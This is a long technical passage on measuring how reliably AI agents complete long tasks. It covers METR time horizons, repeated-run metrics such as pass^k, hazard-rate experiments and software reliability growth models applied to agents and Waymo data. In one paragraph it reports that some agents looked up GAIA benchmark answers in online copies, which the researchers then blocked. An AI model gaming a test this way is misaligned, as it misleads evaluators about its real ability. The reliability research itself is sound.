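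The alternative is to find the task length up to which an agent is more reliable than people. For GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, that length is about four and a half hours, almost twice its 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time). GPT-5 fails more than half of four-hour tasks, but professionals fail slightly more of them.

However, the professionals in METR's data may not have had strong reasons to persist. A contractor who gets stuck can move on to the next task, while an employee who abandons a migration halfway has to explain it to her manager. The comparison is extremely sensitive to motivation. For Claude Opus 4.5, the curves cross at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, so in practice the agent beat the professionals at every length. Assuming that better-motivated people would complete half of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the crossing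 point drops to 36 minutes.

One person's single attempt at a task is a poor guide to what a company gets from its staff. METR's professionals had only the instructions and tools that the agent had, while an engineer on a real migration can also ask a colleague about a field she doesn't understand, have someone review her work, or take another week.

Comparing the agent with people helps the overseer decide who should do a job that has to be done anyway, but it doesn't show whether the job is safe to hand over. If the agent and a lone contractor would each corrupt the billing database one time in five, she should give the job to neither without further checks.

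### What different tasks can show about length

METR's 20-hour tasks are different tasks from its one-hour ones, not longer versions of them. The results can show how often an agent succeeds on a task of a given length drawn at random from the same mix. They are also good for tracking progress, because if METR has underestimated how hard a task is, the error affects all agents alike. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the trend more than any one model's time horizon.

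Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for "messiness", which covers factors such as novelty, limited resources and an environment that changes while the agent works. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones. METR also found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. Both findings suggest that an agent with a 27-hour horizon will do worse on a real migration than its benchmark curve implies.

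Outside software, a task's length may barely predict whether an agent succeeds. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study in which METR found only a weak relation between the time a person needs and AI success on video-understanding tasks. They also cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found a similar result across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. For such work, an overseer who knows that a job takes a person 40 hours could infer little about the agent's chance of success.

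Short tasks in METR's collection differ in kind from long ones. Those under a minute are single steps, including some multiple-choice questions, while those above a minute come from other sets and can involve whole projects. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in the success rate where the two groups meet. If an agent's 99% horizon is 84 seconds, that estimate is based partly on tasks like picking out a file name. A one-minute step in the middle of a migration may be much harder, because the agent has to remember what it did in the previous 20 hours.

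Agents may also fail long tasks for different reasons. One 30-hour task may be hard because it has hundreds of steps where the agent could make a mistake, and another because it depends on a single insight that the agent never has. Failing either task lowers the curve at 30 hours by the same amount. Checkpoints would help with the first task by catching mistakes before the agent builds on them, but with the second they would only reveal sooner that the agent is stuck.

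## Experiments that repeat or lengthen the same task

METR's results can't show whether agents fail more often on long tasks because errors accumulate or because more of those tasks are too hard for them from the start. To try to separate these explanations, some researchers run the same task several times and see how often the outcomes agree, while others make a task longer but keep its steps equally hard.

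### Counting repeated successes

Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of their runs. Agent A always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the others, while agent B solves every task 80% of the time. One run per task can't tell them apart, but repeated runs can. The usual measure is pass^k, the probability that $k$ separate runs of the same task all succeed. If there are $N$ tasks and the agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$, then

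$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,k}$$

| Runs that must all succeed | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 64% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% |
| 8 | 80% | 17% |

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. Agent B has a pass@8 of almost 100%, so a developer could make it look very good or very bad by choosing which of the two measures to report.

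Which agent is better depends on the job. If the company wants its accounts closed every month, agent B would have only a 7% chance of getting through a year without a failure. Agent A would never fail if it can close the accounts at all, and one trial would show whether it can. For a one-off job with a complete check, agent B is the better choice because the overseer can rerun it until the check passes.

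Real agents lie between these extremes. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task, in 2024 with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, recall that OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs on τ-bench's retail tasks but had a pass^8 of 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been 2%, so it must have solved a good share of them almost every time. METR's data show a similar pattern. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

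A tester estimates pass^2 for a task by calculating the share of pairs of runs in which both runs succeed. If four out of five runs succeed, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, but that method overestimates pass^2 on average when there are only a few runs.

### How consistent recent agents are

The final version of the study by Rabanser and colleagues covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The team ran every task five times. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests whether an agent can browse the web and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. It left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier reviewers had found errors in them. Where the developer allowed it, the team switched off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words.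 Outcomes still varied, because server load and rounding in parallel calculations can change what a model writes.

The team also reworded each task in five ways, injected faults into the agents' tools, changed the format of the data, and asked the agents how confident they were in their results. It computed twelve metrics and an overall reliability score from these tests. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the 15 agents' accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Over two years of releases, the reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

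The score leaves out accuracy, so this result doesn't mean that newer agents fail as often as older ones. The least accurate agent, which succeeds in 17% of its runs, scores 0.80 for consistency of outcome because it mostly fails the same tasks every time. An agent with 79% accuracy scores 0.81. In the narrower sense of reliability used here, the share of runs that succeed, the second agent is nearly five times as reliable.

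The tracker's scores also give a rough pass^2. Consistency of outcome is the average of $(2\hat p-1)^2 = 4\hat p^2 - 4\hat p + 1$, and accuracy is the average of $\hat p$, so together they determine the average of $\hat p^2$. The most consistent agent has 79% accuracy and a consistency of 0.87. After a correction for having only five runs, its pass^2 is about 75%, compared with 62% if all tasks were equally hard for it. It is therefore much closer to agent A than to agent B, and most of its failures come from tasks that it fails nearly every time.

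Consistency scores quoted from this study's preprint make agents look less consistent than they are, because its formula gave a task a score of zero if even one of its five runs differed from the rest. The Princeton team corrected the formula after readers pointed out the mistake, and a task solved four times out of five now scores 0.36. The team also found that some agents had looked up GAIA's answers in online copies. It blocked the common copies, since an agent that looks up the answers would appear both accurate and consistent.

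Most agents coped well when their tools failed, but many were sensitive to how the task was worded. If an overseer rehearses a migration successfully and then rewrites the instructions, the rehearsal is weaker evidence that the real migration will succeed.

Even a small failure rate adds up over repeated runs. An agent that completes a given task 97% of the time has only an 86% chance of completing it five times in a row.

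### Repeated runs on longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by the estimated time a person would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and over 2 hours. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, attempted each task three times in each of two setups. In the simpler setup, the average success rates were 76%, 60%, 51% and 52%, from the shortest tasks to the longest. For each length, the paper defines pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, but its tables give only the success rates of single runs.

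Measured by how long the tasks take humans, success fell much more slowly than a constant hazard rate implies, as it does in METR's data. Qwen3 30B solved 76% of the shortest tasks and 22% of those that take 30 minutes to 2 hours. The paper argues that success falls faster than a constant hazard rate would imply, comparing the 22% with a prediction of $0.758^4$, or 33%. The exponent of 4 assumes that the longer tasks are only four times as long. Going by the midpoints of the two ranges, they are about 30 times as long, and a constant hazard rate would predict almost no successes.

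The paper also reports that for the four strongest models, outcomes varied 2.4 to 2.6 times as much on long tasks as on short ones, and treats this as a sign of capability. Most of this difference follows from the models' lower success rates on long tasks, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with success rate $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50%. MiniMax M2.5's success rate drops from 94% to 83%, for which the formula gives a ratio of 2.4, and the paper reports 2.6. For Qwen3 32B, the formula and the paper both give 1.26.

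The results are more useful for showing when runs fail. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the agent completed the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues see this as a sign that an agent persists in its early errors. It could also mean that the long tasks were harder from the start, since these runs failed before much work had accumulated.

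How much scores fell on longer tasks also depended heavily on the kind of work. On a scale that gives partial credit, the average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need 4 to 8 actions from an agent, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

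### What pairs of runs show about the hazard rate

METR's curves flatten as tasks get longer. This could be because the hazard rate falls within each task or because some tasks are easy and others are hard. One run per task isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but Zhao shows how two runs per task can help.

Take a task on which the agent has a constant hazard rate $\lambda$. Two runs at length $t$ both succeed with probability

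$$e^{-\lambda t}\times e^{-\lambda t} = e^{-\lambda(2t)}$$

which is also the chance that a single run would succeed at twice the length. This is true of easy tasks and hard ones alike, so it is also true of their average. If the hazard rate is constant within every task, requiring two successes must halve the 50% horizon, however much the tasks differ from one another.

To allow for other cases, let the hazard rate within each task follow a Weibull curve with shape $a$ (above 1 if it rises, below 1 if it falls). Zhao proves that the chance of $r$ successes in $r$ runs is then

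$$\text{pass}^r(t) = p\left(r^{1/a}\,t\right)$$

where $p$ is the ordinary curve for single runs. For the agent with a 27-hour horizon, requiring two successes would have these effects:

| Hazard rate within each task | 50% horizon for two successes |
|---|---|
| Falls (shape 0.6) | 8.5 hours |
| Constant (shape 1) | 13.5 hours |
| Rises (shape 2) | 19.1 hours |

When the hazard rate rises steeply, each task has something like a breaking point. The agent nearly always succeeds if the task ends before that point and nearly always fails if it continues well beyond it. Separate runs therefore tend to have the same outcome, so requiring a second success lowers the success rate only slightly. When the hazard rate falls, more outcomes depend on luck in the early stages, and separate runs match less often.

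Zhao applied the method to METR's two public collections, which contain 41,629 and 24,008 runs. For Claude Opus 4.6, requiring two successes shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.45 (95% interval 1.2 to 1.9). For the ten leading models in the newer collection, the estimated factors range from about 1.3 to 1.7, all below the factor of 2 that a constant hazard rate implies. In the main analyses, no model in either collection had an interval entirely above 2, so there is no evidence that the hazard rate falls within tasks.

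The evidence that the hazard rate rises is less secure. Runs that start at the same time may share a server fault and fail together, which would look like a rising hazard rate. Zhao therefore repeated the comparison using only runs from separate batches. All five leading models in the older collection still had intervals below 2. In the newer collection, the check was possible for only five leading models, and three of them had intervals below 2. When Zhao kept only the tasks whose human times METR had measured, none of the ten leading models in the newer collection had an interval below 2.

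In *The reliability gap* (2026), Merlet Echavarría found a similar pattern with four runs. As Zhao reports, requiring four successes shortened the 50% horizon by an average factor of 2.33 in METR's older data and 2.39 in the newer data. The factor would be 4 if the hazard rate were constant, and 1 if the agent either always or never solved each task. At the observed factors, a 27-hour horizon for one success would fall to about 11.5 hours for four.

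Zhao's conclusions depend on the spread of difficulty being the same at every task length, although METR drew its short and long tasks partly from different sets. Leaving out the tasks that take a few seconds changed little. The conclusions also require that METR did not favour hard or easy tasks when choosing which to run more often, that the single-run curve is log-logistic, and that runs from separate batches are independent. Zhao looked for excess agreement between runs in the same batch and found none, but the test was weak, detecting a modest correlation of 0.1 in only 5% to 13% of simulations.

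The most important assumption is that a 20-hour task behaves like the first half of a 40-hour one. METR has never given agents the same task at two lengths, so its data can't test this. Without the assumption, the results show only that difficulty for agents grows more than proportionally with the time a task takes humans. A 40-hour task might be more than twice as hard as a 20-hour one because it is harder from the first minute, not because the hazard rate rises as the agent works.

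An overseer can use the agreement between runs without settling that question. On the log-logistic curve with slope 1, an agent with a 27-hour horizon has a 40% chance of completing a 40-hour task picked at random. Suppose the overseer first has it migrate a copy of the billing system, and it succeeds. Among the leading models in the newer data, requiring two successes shortens the horizon by a median factor of 1.43. If the same factor applies to this agent, its chance of succeeding again is about 80%, compared with 63% under a constant hazard rate. After three successful trial runs, the chance that the next run succeeds is about 90%.

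### Making one task longer

Sinha and colleagues lengthened a task whose steps hardly change. They gave a model a long list of five-letter words, each with a number. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had the plan and all the facts it needed, so it could fail only in carrying out the plan. They tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first.

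All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. A constant hazard rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result. That is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect first turn, so the hazard rate probably rose after it.

Models that reasoned before answering lasted much longer. When the team put all the words into a single turn, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (all 2025 models). But if GPT-5's hazard rate was constant, its 99% horizon was only about 98 additions.

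Mittal used a task closer to an agent's normal work. The agent had to follow a hidden chain of items, and could see where each link led only by calling a tool. Seven of the nine models always succeeded on chains of two links. Qwen2.5 72B succeeded on all chains of four links, 87% of those with eight and 13% of those with sixteen. If its hazard rate had stayed constant after eight links, it would have succeeded on 76% of the chains with sixteen. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B each succeeded on 67% of chains with eight links, which implies 45% at sixteen if the hazard rate is constant. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on 27% of the chains with sixteen links, and Llama 3.3 70B on none.

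Chains of the same length are about equally hard, so a mixture of easy and hard tasks can't explain these drops. Instead, the hazard rate seems to have risen. But the evidence is rough, because each percentage appears to come from about 15 runs, and one small model did better with sixteen links than with four. Across all four of Mittal's task types, a curve with a constant hazard rate fitted best for 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In most of the other eight, success held steady and then dropped sharply.

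A hazard rate may rise because the later steps are harder, rather than because the agent gets worse as it works. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, distinguished these possibilities by scoring each part of a task separately. Qwen3 8B, again without reasoning first, processed a ledger of 400 records, one per step. It had to number each record, add two numbers and copy a code, but give a special answer if the same code had appeared before. Serval ran 20 ledgers and repeated the experiment on a second machine.

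The model never got the numbering wrong in 8,000 steps, and its mistakes in adding and copying codes showed no clear rise. But the hazard rate for mistakes in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% to 1.1% per step. Seven of the 20 runs had such a mistake in the first 200 steps, and 12 of the other 13 had their first in the next 200.

However, the model missed codes that had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier about as often late in the run as early on, so it had not become worse at the same job. The extra mistakes came from codes it had seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, which by design could appear only later in the run, and from new codes it mistook for old ones. Across all runs, there was one such false alarm in the first halves and 39 in the second halves. In a migration, the hazard rate could rise in the same way if the last tables depend on decisions from 30 hours earlier, while simple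 conversions stay as safe as they were at the start.

Larger models handled this much better. After step 173, the hazard rate for repeated codes was 28 times lower for Qwen3 32B than for the 8B model. Unusually, the 32B model's hazard rate for all mistakes combined fell as the runs went on. Five of its 20 runs failed within 25 steps and 6 never failed in 400, which implies a rate of at least 1% per step at the start and at most about 0.4% afterwards. The rate may have fallen because some ledgers were harder than others, since each run had its own. The sample is also small, and the result wasn't statistically significant after Serval's strictest correction for testing many hypotheses.

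### Whether errors lead to further errors

Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in models' records of earlier turns. When models answered without reasoning first, these errors lowered their accuracy at turn 100, even for those with more than 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models that reasoned first were just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. They didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why the errors had no effect.

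The runs with a fully correct record are more informative about the hazard rate, because it concerns the chance of a first failure. In these runs the smaller models still lost accuracy by turn 100, but the very large ones stayed nearly perfect. For the very large models, most of the decline in ordinary runs came after the first mistake. If a single mistake spoils the job, this later decline doesn't affect how often the agent succeeds, but it makes the damage harder to repair.

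In Serval's experiment, the model carried an error forward without adding new ones. At about step 100, Serval raised one of the model's record numbers by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message included the correct count, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

In a related test, a single reminder worked less well than a reminder at every step. Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, which made the numbering go wrong in 15 of 20 runs of 200 steps. One correct reminder after the first error restored the count for at least five steps in 8 of those 15 runs, but 4 of those 8 later went wrong again. With a reminder at every step, none of the 20 runs made a numbering error. For an agent on a long migration, this suggests restating key facts often, such as how many rows it has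 moved, and taking them from the database rather than the agent's own notes. But the reminders in the experiment were always correct, and a real system would need a trustworthy source for them.

Adding other kinds of text can do harm. Serval inserted four kinds, including the task's own rules, and each caused numbering errors. Khanal and colleagues gave agents a notepad that they saw again at every turn. The notepad lowered the average score on long tasks for six of the ten models and improved it for none. Shortening the record can also do harm. In Mittal's study, success fell more steeply with length when the models saw only recent turns and a carried-over summary of the state.

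All these experiments on errors used artificial tasks, and they mostly tested small models or models that didn't reason before acting. Leading agents in late 2026 do reason first, and they can run tests that expose their mistakes. The experiments show ways a hazard rate can rise, but they give little evidence of how often this happens when a current agent works on a real migration.

### An experiment that could settle the question

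Experiments that repeat or lengthen the same task give evidence against the idea that agents generally become safer as a task goes on. Zhao found no decline in the hazard rate in METR's data, and the lengthened tasks mostly had constant or rising hazard rates, with Qwen3 32B on the ledgers as the main exception. The falling hazard rate in METR's curves therefore probably comes largely from differences between tasks. An overseer shouldn't assume that an agent which has worked for 20 hours without a visible problem is past the dangerous part.

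To settle the matter, researchers would have to combine the two designs, as Zhao proposes, by running the same realistic tasks many times and stopping them at several lengths. A team could take a hundred 40-hour projects and define what a correct state looks like after 10, 20 and 40 hours of human work. If the hazard rate is constant within each project, the share of pairs of runs of the same project that both pass the 10-hour point should equal the share of single runs that pass the 20-hour point. A larger share of pairs would mean the hazard rate rises, and a smaller share would mean it falls. Differences in difficulty between projects couldn't produce a false result, because each project would be compared only with itself.

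Two additions to the experiment would help explain the result. The team could give a fresh agent a correct half-finished project and compare its failure rate in the second half with that of an agent that had done the first half itself. If the rates were equal, any rise in failures would be due to the second half, not the agent's long record of earlier work. The team could also plant an error at the 10-hour point and measure how often the agent found and repaired it, and whether it made more mistakes in the meantime.

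The main difficulty is defining the intermediate points. One agent may convert the billing tables first and write the tests later, while another does the reverse, so their work after "20 hours" would be quite different. The projects would need stages that every agent completes in the same order. Someone would also have to write a scoring program for each stage and time skilled people on it, which even METR has done for few of its long tasks.

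## Failure records during testing and the growth models fitted to them

Tests that repeat or lengthen tasks measure an agent as it is, but developers usually repair an agent when it fails. Suppose the company rehearses billing migrations on copies of its database. Whenever a rehearsal fails, an engineer looks for the cause, changes a prompt, a tool or the model, and starts the next rehearsal. If the repairs work, failures become rarer, which engineers call reliability growth. The failure record lists the hours of work the agent completed between successive failures, such as 30, 55, 40, 120 and 210.

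A software reliability growth model is a curve that a tester fits to a failure record to predict later failures. It describes the failure intensity, the expected number of failures per hour at a given point in testing. Musa and Ackerman count hours of processor time, because a program can fail only while it is running. For agents, Pan and colleagues suggest counting task-hours or tool calls. In the calculations below, an hour of testing means an hour of task length, so each rehearsal of the 40-hour migration adds 40 hours, however fast the agent works.

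### What the models assume about remaining faults

A fault is a defect that keeps causing failures until someone corrects it. Jelinski and Moranda (1972), in *Software reliability Research*, gave their name to a model in which a program starts with $N$ faults, each causing failures at the same rate $\phi$. Every failure leads at once to a perfect repair, so after $n$ repairs the failure intensity is

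$$\phi\,(N-n)$$

Each repair lowers the failure intensity by the same amount. If the agent starts with 20 faults, the intensity halves after 10 repairs and reaches zero after 20.

*Software models* found that the standard method of estimating $N$ from a failure record often gives misleading answers and occasionally an infinite number of faults. The estimate is infinite when the gaps between failures show no tendency to lengthen, so the record gives no evidence that faults are running out.

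Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, let the failure intensity fall smoothly with test time instead of dropping at each repair. The expected number of failures by test time $T$ is

$$m(T) = a\,(1-e^{-bT})$$

where $a$ is the expected number of failures if testing never stopped, and $b$ is the rate at which each remaining fault causes a failure. All faults are again equally likely to cause failures. Musa and Ackerman fit a curve of this form to 98 failures from 11 processor hours of testing. It puts the eventual total at 105 failures, with 95% limits of 101 and 115, so about seven were still to come.

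In the model that Musa and Okumoto (1984) presented in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, each repair lowers the failure intensity by the same proportion, not the same amount. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so early repairs help most. If the starting intensity is $\lambda_0$, the expected intensity after $n$ failures is $\lambda_0 e^{-\theta n}$, and

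$$m(T) = \frac{1}{\theta}\ln(1+\lambda_0\theta T)$$

The decay parameter $\theta$ measures how much each repair reduces the failure intensity. At $\theta = 1$, a repair reduces it by 63%, and at $\theta = 0.1$ by about 10%. In this model, the expected number of failures has no upper limit. *Using Software Reliability Models to Predict Field Failure Rates* (1988) describes research that applied the model to AT&T's telephone switches, which ran on several million lines of code.

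Duane's power law, from 1964, makes no assumption about individual faults. It treats reliability growth as a learning curve:

$$m(T) = (T/\alpha)^{\beta}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the test time by which the tester expects one failure. Failures become rarer if $\beta$ is below 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, for example, the number of failures doubles when test time quadruples.

### From hours of testing to the chance of completing a task

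The Goel–Okumoto and Musa–Okumoto models treat failures as a Poisson process, as does the usual version of Duane's law. In such a process, the number of failures in one period varies randomly around its expected value and doesn't depend on the number in earlier periods. After $T$ hours of testing, the expected number of failures during a task of length $t$ is $m(T+t)-m(T)$. The chance that the agent completes the task without any failure is therefore

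$$R = e^{-[m(T+t)-m(T)]}$$

For the Musa–Okumoto model with $\theta = 1$, this becomes

$$R = \frac{1+\lambda_0 T}{1+\lambda_0(T+t)} \approx \frac{T}{T+t}$$

After long testing, the starting intensity hardly matters. To complete the 40-hour migration 99% of the time, the agent needs about 3,960 hours of test and repair, or 99 rehearsals. For 99.9%, it needs 39,960 hours, or 999 rehearsals. More generally, the required time is about $t/(\theta(1-R))$, so each extra nine of reliability takes about ten times as much testing. If repairs are less effective, with $\theta$ at 0.1, these testing times are about ten times longer.

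Under the Goel–Okumoto model, the expected number of failures during the task is

$$m(T+t)-m(T) = a\,e^{-bT}(1-e^{-bt})$$

Reducing the failure intensity tenfold takes $\ln(10)/b$ more hours of testing, regardless of how reliable the agent already is. Suppose the agent has 20 equal faults and starts with a failure intensity of 2.6% per hour, or a half-life of 27 hours. Each fault then causes a failure about once in 780 hours, so $b$ is about 1/780 per hour, and each tenfold reduction takes about 1,800 hours, or 45 rehearsals.

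| Reliability on a 40-hour task | Goel–Okumoto, 20 equal faults | Musa–Okumoto, decay 1 | Musa–Okumoto, decay 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3,600 hours | 3,960 hours | 39,800 hours |
| 99.9% | 5,400 hours | 39,960 hours | 400,000 hours |
| 99.99% | 7,200 hours | 399,960 hours | 4 million hours |

Duane's law can be more expensive still. At $\beta = 0.5$, each extra nine takes a hundred times as much testing.

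The overseer can't easily tell from early results which column applies. Suppose the agent starts with the same failure intensity under the Goel–Okumoto model with 20 faults and the Musa–Okumoto model with a decay parameter of 0.1. After 1,000 hours, the first model predicts 14 failures and the second 13. The failure intensity is then about 0.7% per hour under both, and the chance of completing the migration is 76% under one and 75% under the other. But the two models' estimates of the testing needed to reach 99% reliability differ by a factor of 11.

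The difference would show up only much later. Between 3,000 and 5,000 hours, the Goel–Okumoto model predicts 0.4 failures and the Musa–Okumoto model 4.6. A company would need 125 rehearsals to get that far.

In the Goel–Okumoto case, the 99% figure is an average over the possible numbers of remaining faults, and no single agent can have exactly that reliability under the model's assumptions. After 3,600 hours, the expected number of remaining faults is 0.2, so there is an 82% chance that none are left and the agent completes every migration. If one fault is left, the agent will fail 5% of migrations.

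The test hours also have to come from tasks like the migration. Running 3,960 one-hour tasks would give the same assurance as 99 rehearsals only if the risk of failure per hour were the same in both. There were signs in the experiments that lengthened tasks that the hazard rate can rise as a task goes on. If it does, the short tasks would be too easy a test.

### Why rare faults make each nine more expensive

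Real faults differ widely in how often they cause failures. Xingyu Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites Adams's study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

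*Software reliability* describes a controlled experiment with repeated runs, in which a program received independently generated inputs and the failure rate of each fault was estimated. The rates again varied widely, which according to the report invalidates many popular growth models. The logarithm of the program's failure rate fell almost linearly with the number of faults corrected, as the Musa–Okumoto model predicts.

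A wide enough spread of failure rates produces the Musa–Okumoto curve exactly. Let the number of faults with failure rate $\phi$ have density $e^{-\phi/(\lambda_0\theta)}/(\theta\phi)$. Each one has a chance of $1-e^{-\phi T}$ of appearing by test time $T$, so the expected number of failures is

$$\int_0^\infty (1-e^{-\phi T})\,\frac{e^{-\phi/(\lambda_0\theta)}}{\theta\phi}\,d\phi = \frac{1}{\theta}\ln(1+\lambda_0\theta T)$$

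This mixture has about as many faults that cause a failure once every 1,000 to 10,000 hours as faults that cause one every 10,000 to 100,000 hours. Testing for $T$ hours mostly finds the faults that cause failures more often than once every $T$ hours. Finding the next group takes ten times as long and makes failures ten times rarer, so each additional nine of reliability takes ten times as much testing as the one before.

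Musa and Ackerman recommend the logarithmic model when the operational profile is very uneven. In a billing migration, for example, every rehearsal adds up invoices, so a fault in that step will soon appear, but a fault that affects only customers who changed currency during a refund might not appear for years.

The work people give to agents is probably at least as uneven. Agents tended to fail the same tasks across the repeated runs, which suggests that their failure rates differ greatly between situations. An overseer deciding how much to test should therefore assume that each additional nine of reliability will take ten times as much testing as the one before, unless her own records show otherwise.

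### Fifty-one months of Waymo disengagements

Engineers can't tell in advance which growth model will forecast a given system best. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) therefore fitted eight models to one failure record and checked how well each had predicted it. The record contained 528 disengagements that Waymo reported from 51 months of testing self-driving cars on public roads. A disengagement is a failure after which the human driver takes over. Waymo kept updating its software during this time, so the record covers both testing and repair.

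The reports gave only monthly totals of disengagements and miles. The team spread each month's disengagements at random over that month's miles, and repeated this to check how much the random placement affected the results. After each disengagement, each model used the record so far to predict the distance to the next one. The predictions differed, and Goel–Okumoto's were among the most optimistic.

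To check for bias, the team compared these forecasts with what happened. Suppose a model had given a 30% chance that the next disengagement would come within 5,000 miles, and it came at 5,000 miles. The team recorded this as 0.3, and did the same for every forecast. If a model is well calibrated, 30% of these numbers are below 0.3, half are below 0.5, and so on. If half of them are below 0.3, disengagements are coming sooner than forecast, and the model is too optimistic. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic, and Musa–Okumoto was the best calibrated.

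The team then used each model's past errors to correct its later forecasts. For example, if a model had given a 30% chance of a disengagement within a certain distance, but disengagements had come within such distances half of the time, the corrected forecast would raise the probability to 50%. This recalibration removed most of the bias from most models and brought their predictions closer together, but it made Musa–Okumoto slightly too pessimistic.

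A well-calibrated forecast can still be inaccurate. A forecaster who gave the same long-run average every day could be right on average while missing every trend. The team therefore compared pairs of models by how much probability each had assigned to the observed distances. After the 400th disengagement, four recalibrated models performed about equally well, and all four did better than recalibrated Goel–Okumoto, which was still too optimistic.

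At the end of the record, the best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles, which is in effect a 50% horizon. If the failure rate is constant over that distance, the 99% horizon is about 110 miles.

Pan and colleagues found a similar level when they analyzed disengagements in California from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo's cars had one about every 12,000 miles, which at a constant rate implies a median of about 8,400 miles between disengagements. The rate fell by about 2% a month, but after allowing for the uneven spread of disengagements between months, they couldn't distinguish this trend from no change. With the same method, they found clear improvement at Waymo's competitors Cruise and Pony AI. Waymo's longer record had shown reliability improving, so a company that extrapolates from past improvement may be counting on progress that has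 already slowed or stopped.

Zhao and colleagues recommend growth models for planning tests, but not for deciding whether a safety-critical system meets its requirements. Even a model with an excellent past record can be wrong about the latest software change, because the change may have made failures much more common and the forecast won't reflect this until the next failure. Butler and Finelli of NASA also rejected growth models as proof of very high reliability. Zhao and colleagues propose conservative Bayesian inference instead for rare, serious failures.

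The same problem affects the migration. If the agent fails its 99th rehearsal and an engineer rewrites the prompt, the forecast for the real job assumes that this repair works about as well as the previous ones, even though the agent has never run with the new prompt.

Fewer disengagements also don't prove that a car has become safer. Zhao and colleagues point out that drivers who trust an improving car may be slower to take over when they should. A reviewer who has seen fifty good migrations might likewise check the next one less carefully and miss a corrupted table. The record would then show reliability growth even if the agent hadn't improved.

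### How well AI agents fit the assumptions

In ordinary software, an engineer can usually trace a failure to particular instructions and change them. A language model's behaviour all comes from the same billions of numbers, so there is no separate line to correct for each mistake. Pan and colleagues count retraining, policy changes and tighter limits on an agent's actions as repairs, but these also change other behaviour. Teaching the agent to check currencies, for example, might prevent a hundred different failures or only the one that prompted the lesson.

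Repairs to agents are also harder to verify. A conventional program given the same input and state will usually fail again until someone fixes it, but an agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck. If an agent fails a certain migration one time in five, it will pass ten reruns in a row 11% of the time even if the repair did nothing.

Retraining can also introduce failures in work that the agent used to do well. The basic growth models assume this doesn't happen, but it can severely limit how reliable the agent becomes. Suppose updates add faults at a steady rate while testing removes them, and each fault is equally likely to cause a failure. Testing removes faults faster as they accumulate, so the failure intensity settles at the rate at which updates add them. If updates add one fault per 1,000 hours of testing, the agent will eventually fail about once per 1,000 hours and complete 96%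 of 40-hour migrations. More testing won't raise this to 99% unless updates add less than about one fault per 4,000 hours.

*Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (Yim, 2025) examined seven years of outages at machine-learning services with billions of users. Outages became much less common, especially after the first 40 months, but increased in some periods. Standard one-parameter distributions, such as the exponential, fitted the data poorly. Yim attributes this to frequent updates, which keep adding defects while engineers remove others. The results are indirect evidence against growth models, because Yim compared the outages with general statistical distributions and didn't fit growth models such as Musa–Okumoto.

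Yim's data also show that many failures start outside the machine-learning model. In the last three years, 19% of outages involved experiments, 11% data and 9% migrations, compared with 3% for machine learning. More than half of the outages had none of the eight causes Yim tracked, so these shares are incomplete. An agent's failure record will also include faults in its tools and surroundings, which may change at different times from the model.

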